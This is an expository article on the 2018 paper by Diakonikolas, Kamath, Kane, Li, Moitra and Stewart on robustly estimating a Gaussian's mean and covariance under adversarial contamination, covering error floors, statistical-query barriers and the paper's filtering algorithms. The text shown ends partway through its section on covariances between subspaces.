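# "Robustly Learning a Gaussian: Getting Optimal Error, Efficiently" (Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, SODA 2018)

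## The problem and the smallest error any method can reach

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. Its standard test case is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, the bell curve commonly used to model gas particle velocities, body measurements and changes in the logarithm of stock prices. A Gaussian in one dimension is described by its mean μ, the centre of the bell, and its variance σ², which sets the width. In d dimensions, the mean is a list of d numbers, and a d × d covariance matrix Σ replaces the variance. The entries of Σ record how widely each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

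*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives algorithms that estimate a Gaussian's mean and covariance when an adversary has supplied a small fraction ε of the data. The algorithms' error is proportional to ε, however large the dimension d is. The paper appeared online in April 2017 and at SODA, a conference on algorithms, in 2018.

Estimating μ from clean data is easy, because the average of the samples is about as good an estimate as any other. But an adversary who controls even one sample can move the average anywhere. For example, in 10,000 measurements with true mean 0, a single entry of 1,000,000 moves the average by about 100.

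The median, the middle value in sorted order, hardly moves. If 9,900 of the 10,000 values come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and the other 100 lie far off to the right, the median has rank 5,000 among the 9,900 good values. This is roughly the 50.5th percentile of the Gaussian, about 0.0125 above μ, however far out the bad values lie. The standard deviation can be estimated in a similar way, by dividing the median distance of the points from their median by 0.6745, the 75th percentile of the standard Gaussian. Statisticians have had good robust estimates in one dimension for more than fifty years.

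### What the adversary may do

Bad data can come from broken equipment, typing errors, or an overlooked subpopulation in a medical study. Nobody has a good model of such errors, so theorists assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. The results depend heavily on what the adversary is allowed to do.

The oldest model is Huber contamination, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each sample comes from the true Gaussian with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. The adversary can choose any distribution for this second source but must do so before any samples are drawn. Points from the true Gaussian are called inliers, and the rest are called outliers.

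Under additive contamination, the adversary looks at (1 − ε)n inliers and then adds εn arbitrary points. Under replacement contamination, the adversary looks at all n samples and replaces a fraction ε of them, so it can also delete inliers of its choice.

Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) call additive contamination the "strong contamination model". Most later papers use "strong contamination" for replacement, including *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the 2017 paper. A reader who applies the later meaning to the 2017 paper will credit it with a guarantee that it does not prove and that may well be impossible for any fast algorithm to achieve.

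Additive contamination is a harder setting than Huber's because the adversary sees the data first, so the outliers can depend on the inliers and the samples are no longer independent. Later work found that the difference is modest. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) compared adversaries who see the sample with adversaries who have the same powers but must commit in advance. They showed that a simple change makes any algorithm that works against the second kind also work against the first. The change is to collect a larger sample, of the order of n⁴ times some further factors, and run the algorithm on a random subset of n points. Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan had already proved this for adversaries who only add points, which is the comparison between Huber and additive contamination.

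Some growth in the sample is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite the problem of testing whether a Gaussian has mean zero, which takes n samples against a blind adversary who adds points and about n^(4/3) against a sighted one. But the 2018 paper guarantees only that its sample sizes are polynomial, and if polynomial differences are ignored, Huber and additive contamination are the same model. The replacing adversary is equivalent to a different blind adversary, who may alter an ε share of the distribution itself, so the result does not reduce the difference between adding and replacing.

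### Measuring the error

The paper measures error in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If two Gaussians are 0.01 apart, the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between them.

The total variation distance between two Gaussians with identity covariance (every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated) depends only on r, the Euclidean distance between their means. We can choose coordinates so that the means lie on the first axis, at −r/2 and r/2. The event whose probability differs most between the two distributions is then that the first coordinate is positive. The difference is the area under a standard bell curve between −r/2 and r/2. For small r, this region is nearly a rectangle of width r and height 1/√(2π), the height of the curve at its centre, so the total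 variation distance is about r/√(2π), or 0.4r.

Similarly, when two zero-mean Gaussians have covariance matrices close to the identity, the total variation distance between them is at most a constant times the Frobenius norm of the difference between the matrices (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For a general covariance, one first rescales space so that the true covariance becomes the identity. The error after rescaling is called the Mahalanobis distance. Parameter estimates that are accurate after rescaling therefore give a good estimate of the whole distribution.

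### Why the median does not carry over

The error of the obvious estimator in d dimensions, the median of each coordinate taken separately, can grow as √d. With ε = 0.01, an adversary can shift every median by 0.0125 at once by placing the outliers far out in every coordinate, which gives a total error of 0.0125·√d. In 10,000 dimensions the error is 1.25, a total variation distance of about 0.47, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

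In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2019, first circulated in 2016), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues considered this and other natural candidates. Discarding points far from the rest does not fix the sample mean, because a typical inlier is already about √d from μ. Outliers can sit at that distance too, all in the same direction, and shift the mean by ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, is quick to compute, but Lai, Rao and Vempala showed in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) that its error also grows like ε√d.

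The Tukey median, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, does achieve the right error, of order ε in any dimension. It is the deepest point of the data. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through it leaves on one side. The deepest point is close to the ordinary median along every direction at once, not just along the d coordinate axes. Finding it to this accuracy takes only about d/ε² samples, the same order as clean data would require.

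It is hard to compute, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. Even checking a proposed answer is hard, because it requires finding the one direction in which the answer lies too far to one side of the data, and the number of substantially different directions is exponential in d. Sampling directions at random does not help, since the data look Gaussian along almost all of them.

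### The floor under every method

Even with unlimited computing time, there is a limit to how small the error can be. Two distributions are enough to show this. If the adversary can make samples from either one look like samples from the same third distribution, no method can tell from the data which of the two was the true one.

Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) begin with a general version. Take any two distributions p₁ and p₂ at total variation distance ε/(1 − ε). They share a common part p_c, and each has a leftover piece, q₁ or q₂, of weight ε/(1 − ε). Under Huber contamination the adversary may mix in anything with weight ε. So the adversary adds q₂ to p₁, or q₁ to p₂, and either way the result is

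(1 − 2ε)·p_c + ε·q₁ + ε·q₂.

If a method must output either p₁ or p₂, its error is ε/(1 − ε) in one of the two cases. It can do better if it may also output a distribution between them. Two Gaussians with the same variance always have a Gaussian halfway between them, so the lower bound on the error halves.

In the Gaussian case, let p₁ and p₂ have variance 1 and means −α and α. The adversary tries to make the data follow max(p₁, p₂), the upper outline of the two bell curves, scaled down to have total area 1. Before scaling, the area under the outline is 1 + √(2/π)·α, apart from terms of order α³. This kind of contamination only adds data, so the curve (1 − ε)·p₁ must fit under the scaled outline everywhere. To leading order, it fits as long as √(2/π)·α is at most ε, and by symmetry the same is true of (1 − ε)·p₂. The largest α the adversary can hide is therefore √(π/2)·ε.

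The best estimate from such data is 0, which is off by α whichever Gaussian is the true one. So no method can guarantee an error in the mean below √(π/2)·ε, or about 1.25ε. Dividing by √(2π) converts this limit to ε/2 in total variation distance. For ε = 0.01, the limit on the error in the mean is 0.0125, which is how far 100 outliers in 10,000 shifted the median above, so the median is already as good as possible in one dimension. More data would not lower the limit. It also applies to all harder versions of the problem, because the construction uses only one dimension and the weakest adversary.

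The smallest achievable error doubles if the adversary can delete samples as well as add them. Such an adversary can turn the true distribution into any other within total variation distance ε. When α = √(2π)·ε, the Gaussians with means −α and α are both within ε of the one with mean 0, so the adversary can make either look like it. Any estimate of the mean must then be off by at least α in one of the two cases, so the smallest achievable error is about 2.51ε in the mean and ε in total variation distance. The median attains this bound too. For ε = 0.01, if the adversary moves 100 of 10,000 clean values from the left half to the far right, the median lands on the 51st percentile of the true distribution, which is 0.0251 above μ.

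These floors depend on the data being Gaussian. For the wider class of sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails die off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) sketch a higher floor, of order ε·√log(1/ε), which holds even in one dimension and under Huber contamination. For example, a standard Gaussian with its top 1% cut off has a mean of about −0.027, and one with its bottom 1% cut off has a mean of about +0.027. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can put back the missing tail in either case. Both cases then give the same standard Gaussian, so no method can tell them apart, and its error must be at least about 0.027 in one of them. The floor for Gaussian data at this ε is 0.0125, and the ratio between the two floors grows slowly as ε shrinks. A method must therefore assume more than thin tails to reach error of order ε. The paper relies on the median equalling the mean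 along every direction, which is also true of some other symmetric distributions that are smooth near their centre.

### A second barrier, for fast algorithms

With unlimited time, a method can achieve an error of order ε under both replacement and additive contamination. For fast methods, the achievable error seems to differ between the two settings. The evidence comes from *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016), which studies statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm repeatedly chooses a bounded function and receives its average over the data distribution, up to a stated precision, without access to individual samples. Most standard techniques fit this form, including principal components, moment methods and local search.

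Their contaminated distribution may be anything within total variation distance ε of the true Gaussian. This is the blind version of replacement, which the replacing adversary can imitate. For a Gaussian with identity covariance, they proved that a statistical query algorithm cannot efficiently beat an error of order ε·√log(1/ε) by any fixed power of log(1/ε). To do so, it would need either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that simulating one takes a super-polynomial number of samples. Reducing the error to order ε requires complexity of at least d raised to a power of order log(1/ε)^(1/4), which is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. They also found an algorithm that reaches this error with complexity d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε), so the lower bound has roughly the right form.

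The proof uses a distribution on the line that is within ε/100 of a Gaussian with mean ε, but whose first m moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) exactly match those of a Gaussian with mean 0. It places this distribution along one secret direction in d-dimensional space and makes every other direction an ordinary Gaussian. Because the first m moments match, an algorithm has to look at moments of order m + 1. There are about d^(m+1) of these, and m grows as ε shrinks. Trying random directions fails again, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the secret one.

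This requires an adversary who can delete points as well as add them, which Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) explain by the way the adversary can coordinate the two. Suppose the inliers have mean 2ε along some direction and the adversary wants the overall mean to be 0. If the adversary can only add points, the outliers must average about −2, so their squares average at least 4. The average square over all the data then rises from 1 to about 1 + 3ε, which an algorithm with enough samples can detect. By only adding points, the adversary can hide a shift of at most about ε from an algorithm that checks both the mean and the variance. An adversary who can also delete points can bring the variance back to 1 by removing some inliers from the tails.

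The same paper has a matching theorem for covariance. Under replacement, a statistical query algorithm cannot efficiently beat an error of order ε·log(1/ε), even in spectral norm, which measures error only in the worst direction and is more lenient than the Frobenius norm. Neither theorem applies under Huber contamination, but a third theorem, about the number of samples, does. Estimating a covariance to within a factor of two in every direction takes about d samples when time is unlimited, while a fast statistical query algorithm needs close to d². This matters little for the 2018 paper, because Frobenius accuracy takes about d² samples even with clean data.

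The proof covers only one class of algorithms, so a method outside that class could in principle do better under replacement. Diakonikolas and colleagues noted in the first version of the paper, in November 2016, that Gaussian elimination over finite fields, a way of solving exact systems of equations, was the only known approach in machine learning that did not fit the class. They call their bound "strong evidence" of hardness, which seems about right. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) add that a separate analysis, based on low-degree polynomials, points to the same barrier.

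### The rates before the paper, and its three results

Until 2016, every polynomial-time method for the mean had an error of order ε√d. Two groups then independently reduced this error. Lai and colleagues, working with Huber contamination, reached an error of order ε·√(log d) for the mean when the covariance is a multiple of the identity. For a general covariance, their errors in both the mean and the covariance matrix were of order √(ε·log d) times the scale of the data.

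Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) removed the dimension from the error under replacement contamination. They used a filter, which looks for a direction with too much variance and discards points far out along it. Their error was of order ε·√log(1/ε) for the mean with identity covariance. When the mean and covariance were both unknown, it was of order ε·log(1/ε)^(3/2) in total variation distance, from roughly d²/ε² samples. According to the 2018 paper, its way of combining the two estimates lowers the latter error to ε·log(1/ε).

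For the mean under replacement, the statistical query bound suggests that no fast algorithm can improve on that error. No comparable bound was known for additive contamination, where the best fast algorithm's error was still larger than the smallest achievable error by a logarithmic factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) removed this factor in three theorems. Each assumes additive contamination, an ε below a fixed constant and a number of samples n polynomial in d and 1/ε, and each holds with high probability.

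- **Unknown mean, identity covariance.** The total variation error is at most ε/√2 plus a term of order ε/√β + ε³, where β is a number the user chooses. The running time is polynomial in n and (1/ε)^β, so a larger β buys accuracy with time. In the limit the error in the mean is √π·ε, or 0.0177 for ε = 0.01, against a floor of 0.0125. The ratio between them is √2.
- **Zero mean, unknown covariance.** The total variation error is at most Cε, where C is a constant that does not depend on the dimension. The running time is polynomial in n and in 1/ε raised to a power of order log(1/ε)⁴. That is polynomial in d but only quasi-polynomial in 1/ε.
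- **Both unknown.** The error is again at most a constant times ε, and the running time has the same form as for the covariance alone.

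## How the algorithm estimates the mean

When the covariance is the identity, only the mean μ is unknown. The algorithm for this case builds on a filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues circulated in 2016.

### The 2016 filter and where it stalls

Outliers no farther from μ than typical inliers can shift the sample mean by ε√d if they all lie in the same direction from μ. With 100 outliers among 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this shift is 0.1. If the same outliers lie in random directions, their effects largely cancel and the mean shifts by only about 0.01. An algorithm can therefore ignore scattered outliers and look for aligned ones.

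Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that aligned outliers increase the variance. If a fraction ε of the points are outliers, they must lie R/ε from μ on average along some direction to shift the mean by R along it. Their squared distances then average at least R²/ε², so they add at least R²/ε to the inliers' variance of 1 − ε. In the example, R²/ε is 0.1²/0.01 = 1, so the variance along that direction rises from 1 to about 2. In *Robust Statistics, Revisited*, his slides on the 2016 work, Moitra summarizes that an adversary has to disturb the second moment to corrupt the first.

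The direction with the most variance is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix, and the matching eigenvalue is the variance along it. Standard routines compute both quickly, without searching through exponentially many directions.

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) first discards points that are very far from the rest. It then computes the sample mean and the top eigenvector of the sample covariance. If the variance along that eigenvector exceeds 1 by no more than order ε·log(1/ε) (logarithms are natural), the filter returns the sample mean. Otherwise it measures each point's distance from the sample mean along the eigenvector. At most a fraction 2·exp(−T²/2) of a Gaussian with variance 1 lies more than T from its mean. The filter finds a T beyond which the fraction of points is more than four times this bound, with small allowances for sampling error and for error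 in the sample mean, and discards all the points beyond it. At most about a quarter of the discarded points can be inliers. Such a T must exist, because otherwise the outliers could not account for the extra variance. The filter repeats these steps until the variance is small enough, which takes at most about d rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

The adversary can defeat this filter by placing outliers where the tail bound still allows them. exp(−T²/2) falls to ε at T = √(2·log(1/ε)), which is 3.03 for ε = 0.01. If all the outliers are at that distance in one direction, they shift the sample mean by 0.030, compared with a floor of 0.0125. They add about 0.09 to the variance, an increase of order ε·log(1/ε), so the filter accepts the sample mean.

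A more exact test would help only a little. Just 0.24% of inliers lie more than 3.03 from μ along a given direction, so a filter that used the exact Gaussian tail could remove the outliers there while losing few inliers. But the adversary could then move the outliers in to 2.58, a distance that 1% of inliers exceed. Discarding every point at least that far out would remove as many inliers as outliers, and leaving the outliers in place shifts the mean by 0.026. As ε shrinks, both distances grow like √(2·log(1/ε)), so the filter's error becomes an ever larger multiple of the floor.

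### Looking in many directions at once

These outliers move the median of the data along their direction by only 0.0125. Given the few bad directions, an algorithm could use medians along them and the sample mean in all other directions. Combining medians over the whole space takes time exponential in d, as with the Tukey median, but combining them over only about log(1/ε) bad directions takes time polynomial in 1/ε.

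Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) showed that a stronger filter can remove outliers when there are more bad directions than this. Their multi-directional filter scores each point by its distance from the centre in many perpendicular directions at once. An inlier may be far from the centre in one direction but rarely in many.

The table below shows the effect for ε = 0.01. The second column gives the squared distance that 1% of inliers exceed, measured over one, five or twenty perpendicular directions. The last column gives the variance that outliers making up 1% of the data would produce in each direction if they all sat at that distance, with the squared distance divided evenly among the directions.

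| Directions | Squared distance that 1% of inliers exceed | The same, per direction | Variance per direction with hidden outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.056 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 3.0 | 1.020 |
| 20 | 37.6 | 1.9 | 1.009 |

The outliers would need an average squared distance of about 133 to raise the variance to 1.056 in all twenty directions. Fewer than one inlier in 10¹⁷ is that far out, so a filter could remove such outliers while removing almost no inliers.

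The general statement behind these numbers is the Hanson–Wright inequality, which bounds the tails of quadratic functions of a Gaussian. Over k perpendicular directions, the squared distance of an inlier from μ averages k. The inequality implies that the probability of exceeding k + t is at most

2·exp(−c·min(t²/k, t)),

where c is a fixed positive constant. If t is a few times k, this probability is exponentially small in k. So once k is a large enough multiple of log(1/ε), the share of inliers beyond a constant multiple of k is far below ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) point out that bounds on one direction at a time would only justify a cut-off of order k·log(k/ε), which is too lenient. With the lower cut-off, outliers can hide only if their squared distance per direction is at most a constant. The extra variance they can spread over many directions is then of order ε, without the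 logarithm.

Other quadratic functions of the coordinates could serve as scores, but the tail bounds for an arbitrary one are weaker, so k would have to be of order log²(1/ε). A search that takes time exponential in k would then take quasi-polynomial time in 1/ε.

### The steps of the algorithm

The algorithm first runs the 2016 method and moves the origin to the resulting estimate, so that μ is within order ε·√log(1/ε) of the origin. It then repeats the following round, where β is the user's chosen accuracy setting and C is a large constant.

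1. Compute the sample mean and covariance of the remaining points, and list the eigenvectors along which the variance exceeds 1 + ε/β.
2. If the list has at least C·β·log(1/ε) eigenvectors, take that many of them and estimate μ along them by a brute-force search. Score every point by its squared distance from this estimate along the chosen eigenvectors, minus the number of eigenvectors. Discard the points whose scores are too high for a Gaussian, and begin a new round.
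3. If the list is shorter, stop. Use the brute-force search for the part of μ that lies along the listed eigenvectors, and the sample mean for the rest.

Theorem 7 covers the filter in step 2. With k eigenvectors, the inliers' scores average close to zero, because their squared distances average k and the score subtracts k. The average score over all the data is at least k·ε/β, since the variance along each eigenvector is at least ε/β too high. With k = C·β·log(1/ε), this is C·ε·log(1/ε). Outliers make up at most a fraction ε of the data, so their scores must average about C·log(1/ε) or more, and scores that high are extremely rare among inliers.

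The filter therefore looks for a threshold T, at least of order log(1/ε), where the share of points beyond T is more than exp(−aT) plus an allowance for sampling error. Here a is a constant. The filter discards the points beyond T. By the Hanson–Wright inequality, the share of inliers beyond T is at most about the square of exp(−aT). Because T is large enough to make exp(−aT) smaller than ε, inliers make up at most a share ε of the discarded points, apart from sampling error. For ε = 0.01, this is one in a hundred, compared with one in four for the 2016 filter. Each round discards at least one point unless the algorithm stops, so there are at most n rounds.

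Step 3 relies on the fact that a shift of R in the mean adds R²/ε to the variance. Outside the listed directions, the variance is at most 1 + ε/β, and setting R²/ε equal to the excess ε/β gives R = ε/√β. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) take this as the largest error that the sample mean can have outside the listed directions.

That bound appears to be too small, because outliers also reduce the inliers' share of the sample. Suppose all the outliers lie half a standard deviation from μ in the same direction. They shift the mean by ε/2, but the variance along that direction falls to about 1 − 0.75ε, so no test for excess variance can detect them. Outliers can lie one standard deviation from μ without raising the variance, and this shifts the mean by ε however large β is. The corresponding lemma in Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) has an additional term of order ε, which covers this case.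 The whole algorithm's error is still of order ε, but the constant may be larger than the 2017 paper states.

### The search inside the few bad directions

The brute-force search estimates μ within a k-dimensional space. It starts from a net, a finite set of directions chosen so that every direction is close to one in the set. Along each direction in the net, the search computes the median of the data, which is within √(π/2)·ε of the true mean along that direction, up to smaller terms. So for each direction, μ must lie in a slab, the region between two parallel flat walls, centred on the median and 2·√(π/2)·ε thick. For ε = 0.01, each slab is about 0.025 thick.

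Since μ lies in every slab, it lies in their intersection, which is a convex body. No two points in this body are much more than 0.025 apart, because some direction in the net is nearly parallel to the segment between them, and the slab for that direction contains both points.

The search must still choose one point of this body as its estimate. The safest choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the body, since the error is then at most the ball's radius. On a line, a body of length 0.025 needs a radius of 0.0125. In the plane, an equilateral triangle with sides of 0.025 needs a radius of 0.0145. The corresponding shapes in higher dimensions need larger balls, but Heinrich Jung proved in 1901 that the radius never exceeds the diameter divided by √2 in any dimension. Here that limit is √π·ε, or 0.0177. The floor is √(π/2)·ε, so the factor of √2 between the paper's guarantee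 and the floor comes from Jung's theorem.

The algorithm finds the centre by trying every point of a fine grid and keeping one that is close enough to all parts of the body. Both the grid and the net grow exponentially with k. Since k is at most of order β·log(1/ε), the search takes time polynomial in exp(β·log(1/ε)) = (1/ε)^β.

### Why the filter must spare the inliers

Any filter removes some inliers. If it removed a fraction ε of them, the remaining data could look like data under replacement contamination, where fast algorithms seem unable to reach an error of order ε. The algorithm must therefore remove a fraction of the inliers well below ε.

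The 2016 analysis measured progress by adding the share of outliers still present to the share of inliers lost. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) changed this measure to

Δ = ψ + φ·log(1/φ),

where ψ is the number of remaining outliers and φ the number of lost inliers, each divided by the number of points that remain. At the start no inliers are missing, so Δ is at most ε. The authors prove that Δ falls every time the filter discards points.

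Because of the logarithm, losing 0.1% of the inliers adds about 0.007 to Δ, so the filter has to remove at least 0.7% of the data as outliers to compensate. With ε = 0.01, Δ can never exceed 0.01, so φ can never exceed about 0.15%. In general, φ is at most of order ε/log(1/ε).

Losses this small are harmless even if they all come from one tail. Cutting off the top 0.15% of a standard Gaussian moves its mean by only about 0.005, compared with 0.027 for the top 1%.

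Theorem 6 combines these parts into a guarantee for a single round. If Δ is at most ε at the start, the round returns either an estimate with an error of order ε or a smaller set of points with a smaller Δ. The full algorithm repeats rounds until one returns an estimate.

### The guarantee and its cost

Theorem 1 is the guarantee for an unknown mean from the previous section. In its exact form, the total variation error is at most

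(1/√2 + O(1/√β + ε²))·ε.

Here O(x) means at most a constant times x.

Getting close to the limit of 1/√2 requires a lot of computation, because the running time is polynomial in (1/ε)^β. With β = 10, the term 1/√β is still 0.32, and for ε = 0.01 the quantity (1/ε)^β is 10²⁰. In practice a user would have to accept a small β and a larger constant. The paper also describes several of the algorithm's constants only as sufficiently large, so anyone implementing it would have to choose their values.

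The doubt about step 3 could raise this limit. The errors inside and outside the listed directions are perpendicular, so they combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the error outside can be as large as ε, the combined bound for large β is about √(π + 1)·ε, or 2.04ε, instead of 1.77ε. This is 1.6 times the floor, compared with the 1.4 times stated in the paper. A finer argument might still recover the smaller constant, because the adversary may not be able to maximize both errors at once.

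Theorem 5 is the more detailed version. It bounds the error in the mean itself and gives an explicit sample size, of order

(d·log(d/(γεδ)))⁶ / (γ²ε²),

where δ is the probability of failure and γ sets how closely the inliers must resemble a Gaussian. Ignoring the logarithm and setting γ to 1 leaves d⁶/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ points, which would fill about 320 petabytes at eight bytes per number. The logarithm would multiply this by at least another 190,000. The 2016 filter needs about d/ε² points, again ignoring logarithms, which is 40,000 in this case.

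The bound is so large partly because the proof requires the inliers to meet strict conditions. For every hyperplane, for example, the share of inliers on each side must match the Gaussian share to within about γε/d. Similar conditions apply to quadratic functions. Once the inliers meet these conditions, the rest of the proof uses no randomness, so it holds even though the adversary chose the outliers after seeing the inliers. The authors did not try to optimise the sample size beyond making it polynomial. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) later reduced it to d/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

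## How the algorithm estimates the covariance

When the mean is zero and the covariance is unknown, the algorithm again starts from the 2016 method of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019), which estimates the covariance with an error of order ε·log(1/ε). The algorithm uses this estimate to rescale the data so that their new covariance, Σ, is within ξ of the identity matrix I in Frobenius norm, where ξ is of order ε·log(1/ε). It must then remove the factor log(1/ε) from the error.

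### From a matrix to quadratic polynomials

Each entry of Σ is an average. With mean zero, the entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. More generally, take any symmetric matrix M whose squared entries add up to 1, and define the quadratic polynomial

p(x) = (xᵀMx − tr M)/√2,

where tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M. For a standard Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance I, every such p has mean 0 and variance 1, so these polynomials are called normalised. One example is (x₁² − 1)/√2, whose average gives the variance of the first coordinate. Another is x₁x₂, whose average is the covariance of the first two.

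If the covariance is Σ, the mean of p is ⟨M, Σ − I⟩/√2, where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. If two covariance matrices differ by D, the means of p therefore differ by ⟨M, D⟩/√2. This difference is largest when M is proportional to D, where it equals the Frobenius norm of D divided by √2. So estimating Σ to Frobenius error of order ε is the same task as estimating the mean of every normalised quadratic to within order ε. Lemma 10(ii) of Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) and the conference version both omit the factor 1/√2, but the omission affects only constants.

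The algorithm uses quadratics to estimate the covariance, as it used directions to estimate the mean. The median was a good robust estimate along a direction because a Gaussian is symmetric. Most quadratics, however, have skewed distributions, so their median can differ from their mean. For instance, the square of a standard Gaussian variable has mean 1 and median 0.455.

Subtracting this known gap is not enough. If x₁ has variance 1 + s, the mean of x₁² rises by s but its median rises by only 0.455s, so the corrected median misses more than half of the change. Dividing by 0.455 would fix this for a single square. But a general quadratic is a sum of many squares with different weights, some of them negative, and no single factor converts a shift in its median into a shift in its mean.

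### Estimating the mean of one quadratic

Theorem 9 gives an estimator that works for a single quadratic p. It clips each value of p to the interval [−T, T] and averages the results. After clipping, outliers making up a fraction ε of the data can move the average by only about Tε.

But clipping also removes part of the inliers' contribution. To restore it, the estimator simulates points from a standard Gaussian, computes how far their values of p lie beyond ±T on average, and adds the result to the clipped average. It uses simulated points because the data's values beyond ±T may come from outliers.

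The simulated points have covariance I instead of Σ, so their tail is slightly wrong. The authors prove that the mistake is small, because most of the difference between the two distributions of p lies near their means. Their proof writes p as a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables and changes the weights one at a time from their values under I to their values under Σ. Each change affects the part beyond T mainly when the sum is already large, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. With T of order log C, the total error is at most

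‖Σ − I‖/C + O(log C)·ε,

where ‖Σ − I‖ is the Frobenius distance and C can be any constant.

For p = (x₁² − 1)/√2, a direct calculation shows that raising T from 3 to 8 reduces the error left by the wrong tail from about 15% to 0.6% of the initial error in the mean of p. It also increases the error that the outliers can add from about 3ε to about 8ε.

Repetition gives the best of both. Suppose that each round turns a Frobenius error e into at most e/2 + Kε, for some constant K. After j rounds, the error is at most

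e/2ʲ + (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)·Kε ≤ e/2ʲ + 2Kε.

If e starts at ε·log(1/ε), the first term falls to ε after about log₂ log(1/ε) rounds. The total is then (2K + 1)·ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, log(1/ε) is 13.8, so four rounds are enough. A single round with C = log(1/ε) would leave an error of order ε·log log(1/ε).

For each new round, the algorithm needs a better estimate of the whole covariance matrix so that it can rescale the data again and simulate the tail more accurately. It therefore has to improve the estimates for all quadratics together.

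### Why the filter for the mean does not carry over

Two quadratics are perpendicular if their product averages zero under the standard Gaussian. In d dimensions there are d(d + 1)/2 perpendicular quadratics, or 5,050 for d = 100, and a brute-force search over their combinations would take time exponential in that number. The algorithm for the mean avoided such a search by testing for excess variance, which worked because the inliers had variance 1 in every direction.

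The variance of a quadratic depends on Σ, which is unknown. Suppose the data has no outliers and its coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 1.05 in the first coordinate and 1 in the others. Then x₁x₂, x₁x₃, …, x₁x_d are d − 1 orthogonal quadratics that each have variance 1.05, which is 5% more than if Σ were the identity. If ε is 0.01, a filter with a threshold of 1 + ε would flag all these quadratics, and any points it removed would be good data.

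The algorithm must therefore tolerate an excess of order ξ, which is larger than ε by a logarithmic factor. As with directions, outliers that shift the mean of p by K add about K²/ε to the average of p². If the excess is at most of order ξ, then K is at most of order √(ξε), which is still an improvement on ξ. For example, if ξ = ε·log(1/ε), then √(ξε) = ε·√log(1/ε).

### One round of the algorithm

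The authors call a single round ImproveCov. It goes through these steps:

1. Compute the average of xxᵀ over the remaining points and list the eigenvectors along which the variance exceeds 1 + Cξ. If there are more than order log(1/ε) of them, apply the multi-directional filter from the previous section and end the round. Otherwise, let V be the space they span and W the space perpendicular to it.
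2. Collect perpendicular quadratics on W for which the average of p² exceeds 1 by more than a constant times ξ. If there are at least k, where k is of order log⁴(1/ε), apply a degree-four filter and end the round.
3. Estimate the covariance within V and the covariance within W.
4. Estimate the covariances between V and W, using fresh data, and return the whole matrix.

A round that ends in a filter returns a smaller data set with a lower value of Δ, the progress measure from the mean algorithm. According to Theorem 11, a round that reaches step 4 returns a matrix at most half as far from Σ as the identity matrix I is. This cannot hold at every distance, since it would require a perfect estimate whenever Σ = I. The halving relies on √(ξε) being a small fraction of ξ, so it stops once ξ falls to a constant times ε, which is small enough for the final result.

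In step 3, V has about log(1/ε) dimensions, so it has only about log²(1/ε) perpendicular quadratics. The algorithm builds a net over their combinations, applies the clipped estimator to each member of the net, and uses convex optimization to find a matrix that agrees with all the estimates. It does the same on W for the quadratics from step 2, of which there are fewer than k. For all other quadratics on W, it uses the sample average, whose error is at most of order √(ξε). Theorem 10 combines the two kinds of estimate.

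### The degree-four filter

If step 2 finds k quadratics p₁, …, p_k whose average squares are too large, the obvious score for a point, the sum of their squares, can vary too much among the inliers because it is a degree-four polynomial. For the quadratics x₁x₂, x₁x₃, …, the score is x₁² times a sum of k squares, or roughly k·x₁², so its standard deviation is about 1.4k. An inlier with a large x₁ would get a high score from all k quadratics.

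The filter therefore removes the lower-degree part of each square. In the example, x₁²xⱼ² becomes (x₁² − 1)(xⱼ² − 1). The sum of these terms, called Q, has a standard deviation of only about 2√k. The authors prove that Q has a standard deviation of order √k for any k perpendicular quadratics.

After step 1, no direction in W has a variance above 1 + Cξ, so the lower-degree parts can account for only a limited share of the excess, and the filter can drop them. The rest of the excess must appear in Q and come from the outliers, so the average of Q over the outliers is at least of order kξ/ε. This is of order k even in the last rounds, when ξ is close to ε.

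The tails of Q determine how large k must be. The share of inliers more than t standard deviations above the mean is at most about exp(−A√t), where A is a constant, which falls much more slowly than a Gaussian tail. To bring this share below ε, t must be of order log²(1/ε), so the cut-off is √k·log²(1/ε). Outliers with an average of order k exceed this cut-off only if √k is at least of order log²(1/ε), so k must be of order log⁴(1/ε).

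According to Theorem 16, the filter then lowers Δ. The printed theorem uses a threshold of order ε for the excess, while the algorithm and the proof use ξ. The intended threshold must be ξ, because with ε the theorem would fail on the example where x₁ has variance 1.05 and there are no outliers.

### Recovering the covariances between V and W

Good estimates within V and within W do not determine Σ, because they leave out a block A, which contains the covariance of every coordinate in V with every coordinate in W.

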